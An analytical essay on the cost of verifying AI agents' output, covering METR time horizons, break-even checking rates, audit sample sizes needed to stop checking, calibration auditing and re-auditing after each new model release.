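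An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt at a task it has just failed has only a 17% chance of success. Reviewing that attempt saves time only if the review takes less than a sixth of the task's length. A user who could recognise the tasks the agent always gets right would do much better, because delegating those saves time whenever checking is quicker than doing the work.

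### From benchmark tasks to real work

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were off by as much as people's times typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be between about 12 and 62 hours.

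The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early growth in horizons overstates how much the models improved.

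The kind of task affects how long oversight takes more than these corrections do. METR's tasks are mostly well specified, and a program can grade them. The task lengths also come from the times of people who knew little about the project beforehand. If someone familiar with the code could do a "27-hour" task in 10 hours, then at a 50% success rate a check would have to take less than 5 hours, not 13.5, for the agent to save them time.

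Agents do worse where success is harder to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for employees.

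*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of this gap, comparing benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's. That implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. With the 10 minutes of fixed overhead and the 27% checking rate assumed above, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves time only on tasks longer than about 19 minutes, so tasks at those horizons wouldn't be worth delegating.

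Critics have objected that the capability index behind the extrapolation may be a poor measure, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The second objection could matter a lot, because if more than a fifth of the tasks that people give to agents at each task length were impossible, no agent would reach an 80% success rate at any length.

### Does human time set the limit?

Catalini and colleagues expect oversight to fall further behind, because in their model the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the *measurability gap*. The two costs divide work into four zones:

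| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, succeeded where a person could judge an output in seconds. Catalini and colleagues argue that longer and riskier tasks move work into the runaway risk zone, where a firm can profit from using unchecked outputs because it keeps the gains while others bear part of the losses.

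Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs trains fewer future experts, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the *missing junior loop*. Experienced staff also turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them, which the paper terms the *codifier's curse*. Using AI to check AI doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because models with the same blind spots approve each other's errors and create false confidence.

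The number of qualified reviewers would probably fall slowly. If a firm with 100 reviewers loses 8% of them each year and trains four replacements instead of eight, it still has 83 after five years. At the current rate, agents' time horizons would double about 17 times in that period. The growth in agents' work is therefore the more urgent problem, although a shortage of reviewers would also take years to fix.

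Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, predicts that human effort will stay proportional to the size of the task until an agent can do the whole task alone. In this model, a task consists of E decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify each one. Checking, correcting errors and dividing up the work add constant amounts of effort per decision: c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is then

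H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E.

A better agent lowers the four numbers in brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that could correct most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Effort stops growing with task size only if all four numbers reach zero.

The model also predicts smaller teams, because agents increase the work that colleagues have to fit together. With Liang's example settings, the team size that finishes a large project fastest falls from 100 people without AI to 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten, and the project takes 55% as long.

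Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows directly from the assumptions, so the simulations can't confirm it. The formula also assumes the agent stays the same as tasks get longer, but in practice both change. Suppose again that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every step, and that a person wants each stretch of work between checks to be at least 80% reliable. An agent that gets 99% of steps right needs a check every 22 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right needs one every 223. In both cases, the interval between checks is about a third of the agent's 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for a 1-hour horizon and 8.7 hours for a 27-hour one. A task as long as the agent's 50% horizon therefore needs about three checks, though each check covers more work when the horizon is longer.

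### What the evidence supports

METR's first developer trial fits Liang's prediction, since AI doesn't seem to have slowed long tasks more than short ones. But few of those tasks took more than a couple of hours, which is a narrow range for testing how effort grows. Liang also cites a 2024 Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, in which each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and 7.2% less stability. This correlation dates from when agents were much weaker, and the survey doesn't measure how effort changes with task size.

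At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew, which fits the concern about human checking capacity. But reversals of earlier changes didn't become more common, so the hidden damage that Catalini and colleagues predict hasn't shown up there, at least by that measure.

The strongest evidence that checking can keep up comes from the translation of Bun and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where programs did most of the checking.

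Both cases are compatible with the two models. Liang accepts that tests and proofs can stop checking effort from growing with the size of the output, and Catalini and colleagues include a zone for work that people can afford to verify. The cases show that this zone can include enormous tasks. The disagreement is about how much valuable work has a test or proof that captures what the user wants.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) observes that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is formal, automatic and takes few resources. It describes two obstacles in other fields. The first is that results may take years even when the measure of success is clear, as in a drug trial, which faster AI reviewers don't shorten. The second is that nobody may yet have a suitable measure for an automatic test to use, as with a new concept whose value appears only once people have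 built theories on it.

Where checking tools do work, their value rises as agents become more reliable. The speedup from delegation is 1/(k/T + 1 − p), ignoring the agent's own running time:

| Agent's success rate | Speedup if checking takes 27% of the task's length | Speedup if checking takes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 97.5% | 3.4 | 13.3 |

Better checking alone multiplies the speedup by 1.4 and a better agent alone by 2.6, but the two together multiply it by about 10. People using the unreliable agent spend most of their time redoing failures. Once the agent is reliable, checking takes up 92% of the time they still spend, so a company that has just bought a much better agent may gain more from improving its tests than from upgrading the agent again.

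The table assumes the cheaper check is as good, which wasn't true of the SWE-bench tests or the AI reviewers in CR-Bench-v2. Some of the apparent saving from such tools comes from letting more errors through.

### More outputs than people can read

One person can now run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who often use coding agents in concurrent sessions, write code faster and run more experiments. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

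Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, states that the effort needed to check one piece of work, multiplied by the number of pieces, has to stay within a scientific community's capacity. The same limit applies to a company. A team with 400 hours a month for checking can handle 200 outputs at two hours each. If its agents produce 800 outputs and better tools halve the time per check, the team can check 400 and the other 400 go unchecked.

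If the team requested those outputs itself, this is probably an improvement. The team can read the 400 that look most promising and discard the rest, which wastes only some computing. The danger is that the team will use the unread outputs anyway.

More outputs also raise the real price of a check, even if wages stay the same. When a team has no spare hours, checking one output means leaving another unread, so the check also costs whatever the team would have gained from the other one. If that gain is $500 and a reviewer's time costs $200, an output is worth checking only if its expected value is more than $700, so the team may no longer have reason to look for modest successes that were once worth finding.

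People who receive reports, such as curl's maintainers, have less choice because they can't safely ignore one that may describe a real flaw. Ma doubts that better AI alone will help them or the readers of scientific papers. Better generators let one person produce many more plausible papers, and even a better checker has to examine each one. Paper mills can also keep using weak systems after better ones become available. Reviewers have also started to hand their work to AI, and Ma cites a report that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

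Ma proposes that authors do some of the work that every reader now repeats. They would prepare a *blueprint* that records a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions, and the links between them, so that a reader can check one step without reconstructing the whole argument. If a blueprint takes the author five hours to prepare and saves each reader 30 minutes, ten readers together save as much time as the author spent. Ma has built a prototype. An agent could reduce the author's work by preparing the blueprint, but someone would then have to check that it matched the paper.

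### The cost of showing that checks can stop

As long as checking is worthwhile, the best amount of time to spend on it falls only with the logarithm of the error rate. The user gains more if the error rate is low enough to stop checking altogether, but must first establish that it is that low.

This takes *audits*, which are thorough checks of randomly chosen outputs. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n audits find no errors is (1 − q)^n. A user who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than q needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

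n = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q), or about 3/q.

Lijo applies this to the one-page briefs described earlier, where an escaped error cost 600 minutes and the break-even error rate was 0.85%. The user needs 352 audits in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task. The number depends heavily on the stakes:

| Cost of an escaped error | Break-even error rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10% | 29 |
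| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 352 |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.083% | about 3,590 |

A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent whose true error rate is half the break-even rate has only a 22% chance of getting through all 352 audits without an error. Planning about 560 audits and allowing one error raises that chance only to about 31%. An agent with a tenth of the break-even error rate passes the 352 audits about 74% of the time.

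The 95% standard may be stricter than the decision requires. If a user initially considers every error rate equally likely and cares only about the average loss, about 117 clean audits are enough to bring the expected error rate below 0.85%. A user who could not withstand a run of bad errors should want more evidence.

Auditing also has to save more time than it takes. Suppose a user checks each brief for 12.3 minutes, the best time for a 10% error rate, and then switches to an agent whose true error rate is 0.1%. If a thorough audit takes 25 minutes, auditing 352 briefs takes about 74 hours longer than checking them as usual. Once the agent has passed, each unchecked brief saves about 11.8 minutes, after allowing for missed errors. The user recovers the 74 hours after about 380 more briefs, or roughly 730 in total.

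### Can the agent's confidence guide the checks?

Checking only the outputs that the agent is unsure about would take less effort. This works if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs it rates as 99% likely to be right are right 99% of the time. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that calibration gets harder to verify as errors become rarer.

Let ε be the model's error rate and m the number of outputs whose correctness the auditor knows. L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Wang proves that in the worst case, the error in any estimate of the average gap is at least of the order of

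(Lε / m)^(1/3),

apart from a logarithmic factor. An auditor who wants to detect a gap as large as the error rate itself needs this quantity to be no larger than ε, so m has to grow in proportion to L/ε². Halving the error rate makes the audit four times as large. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test instead of sampling at random, m grows only in proportion to 1/ε. With L = 1 and constant factors left out of the last two columns, the numbers grow like this:

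| Error rate | Clean audits to show that the rate is no higher | Calibration from a random sample | Calibration with chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 400 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Wang's slogan, "better models are harder to audit", therefore applies to calibration. Wang estimates that on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, differences in calibration must be about 4.7 times as large as differences in accuracy to be measurable. But if a user needs only the error rate and the break-even rate stays at 0.85%, the user needs 352 audits with no errors however good the agent is, and a better agent is more likely to pass them.

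Wang also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without knowing any of the right answers. A calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce the same outputs with the same stated confidence, so a judge who sees only those can't tell them apart. This applies to AI judges, however capable, but it is a worst-case result. A judge that can often work out the right answer may still be useful in practice, and the user can measure how useful by having people audit a sample of its verdicts.

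The theorems assume that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and the main lower bound also assumes that most confidence scores are close to the model's true accuracy. Wang tested the results on six language models answering benchmark questions. Agents' code changes and reports rarely come with reliable confidence scores, so these results are only a rough guide to auditing agents. For a chain of K steps, each of which can magnify a gap by a factor of L, Wang finds that the work needed for an audit can grow as L^K. With ten steps and L = 2, that is a factor of 1,024. Auditing may be much easier than in this worst case if an agent's steps correct earlier mistakes.

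### When a new model restarts the count

An audit applies to the model that the user tested. METR added results for four successive OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026, so a company that always uses the latest one may have to repeat its audit every few months. Wang makes a similar point about gradual drift. If calibration worsens by one percentage point a month and the user can tolerate a two-point decline, an audit remains valid for two months.

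With a new model every 13 weeks, a team that produces 20 briefs a week finishes only 260 before the next change, too few to complete the 352 audits. A team that produces 100 a week completes them in three and a half weeks and can skip checks for the other nine and a half. To recover the cost of the audits within the 13 weeks, a team in the example above needs to produce about 56 briefs a week. Large users can therefore recover the cost of showing that an agent needs no checking, while small users may have to keep checking an equally good agent.

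A team can reuse some of what it learned from auditing the old model. If the audits established the right figures for 352 briefs, a program can compare a new model's figures with them in minutes. This is harder for code or proofs, where a new solution can be correct without resembling the old one. The stored tasks may also leak into a new model's training data or stop resembling the team's current work, so the team needs some fresh audits.

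Vendors or groups of users could also share audits, which would help small teams most. But the 352 audits have to cover the same kind of task, and a pooled error rate can be low even when one company's rate is high. A small team without comparable shared results has to either stay with an older model that has passed its audits or move to a newer one and keep checking it.
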